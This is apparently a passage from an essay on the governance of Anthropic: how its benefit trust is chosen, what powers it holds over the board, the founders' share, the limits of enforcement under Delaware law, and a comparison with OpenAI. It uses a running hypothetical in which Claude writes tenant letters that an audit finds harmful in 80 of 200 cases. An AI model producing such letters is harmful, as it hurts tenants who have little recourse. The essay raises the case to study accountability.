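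Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees who disapprove of a colleague can decline to re-elect her. Grant and Keohane count judgment by peers as a form of accountability, but it is weaker when the peers chose one another, and the people the trust exists to benefit take no part in it.

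The trust's main power is to appoint and remove four of the seven directors, which it holds through a single special share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If trustees thought Claude wrote cruel letters to tenants, they could advise the company or replace directors. Replacing directors is a severe penalty, and trustees would be very unlikely to use it over a letter that left out a repair date.

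A power to appoint directors is also worth less if nobody uses it. In early October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and loops reports that the director who had held it resigned in May. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

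The seven founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Their share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the arrangement requires substantial agreement from several parties, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees can vote their shares only on certain limited matters. Tenants and the general public have no vote on the trust unless they own shares, and even then the founders can outvote them on general matters.

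The trust's purpose is equally hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its goals, but only if they own 2 per cent of it or $2 million worth of its shares, whichever is less. Under the same law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. A pension fund with enough shares could therefore sue Anthropic for neglecting tenants, but a tenant couldn't.

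OpenAI gave an outsider a larger role in 2025, when it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, an elected official who can act as a surrogate in Rubenstein's sense. Under the memorandum, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker also notes that such powers are limited, because many directors sit on both boards and the companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

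Secrecy makes trustees harder to judge. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the rules that govern the trust. The filing made the trust's powers over the board much clearer. Anthropic has also begun to publish an annual account of its work. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including that everyone should share in AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary by the trust.

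This is a real example of published reasons, but the company chose the goals and assesses itself. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The report's foreword mentions that Anthropic asked 81,000 people in 159 countries, all of them Claude users, what they wanted from AI. The trustees could ask for a similar survey of people who receive what Claude writes.

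They could also have the housing lawyer report to them rather than to the managers whose work she criticises. They could then read her audit of 200 letters, ask the directors they appointed why 80 of the letters were harmful, and publish the answer in next year's report.
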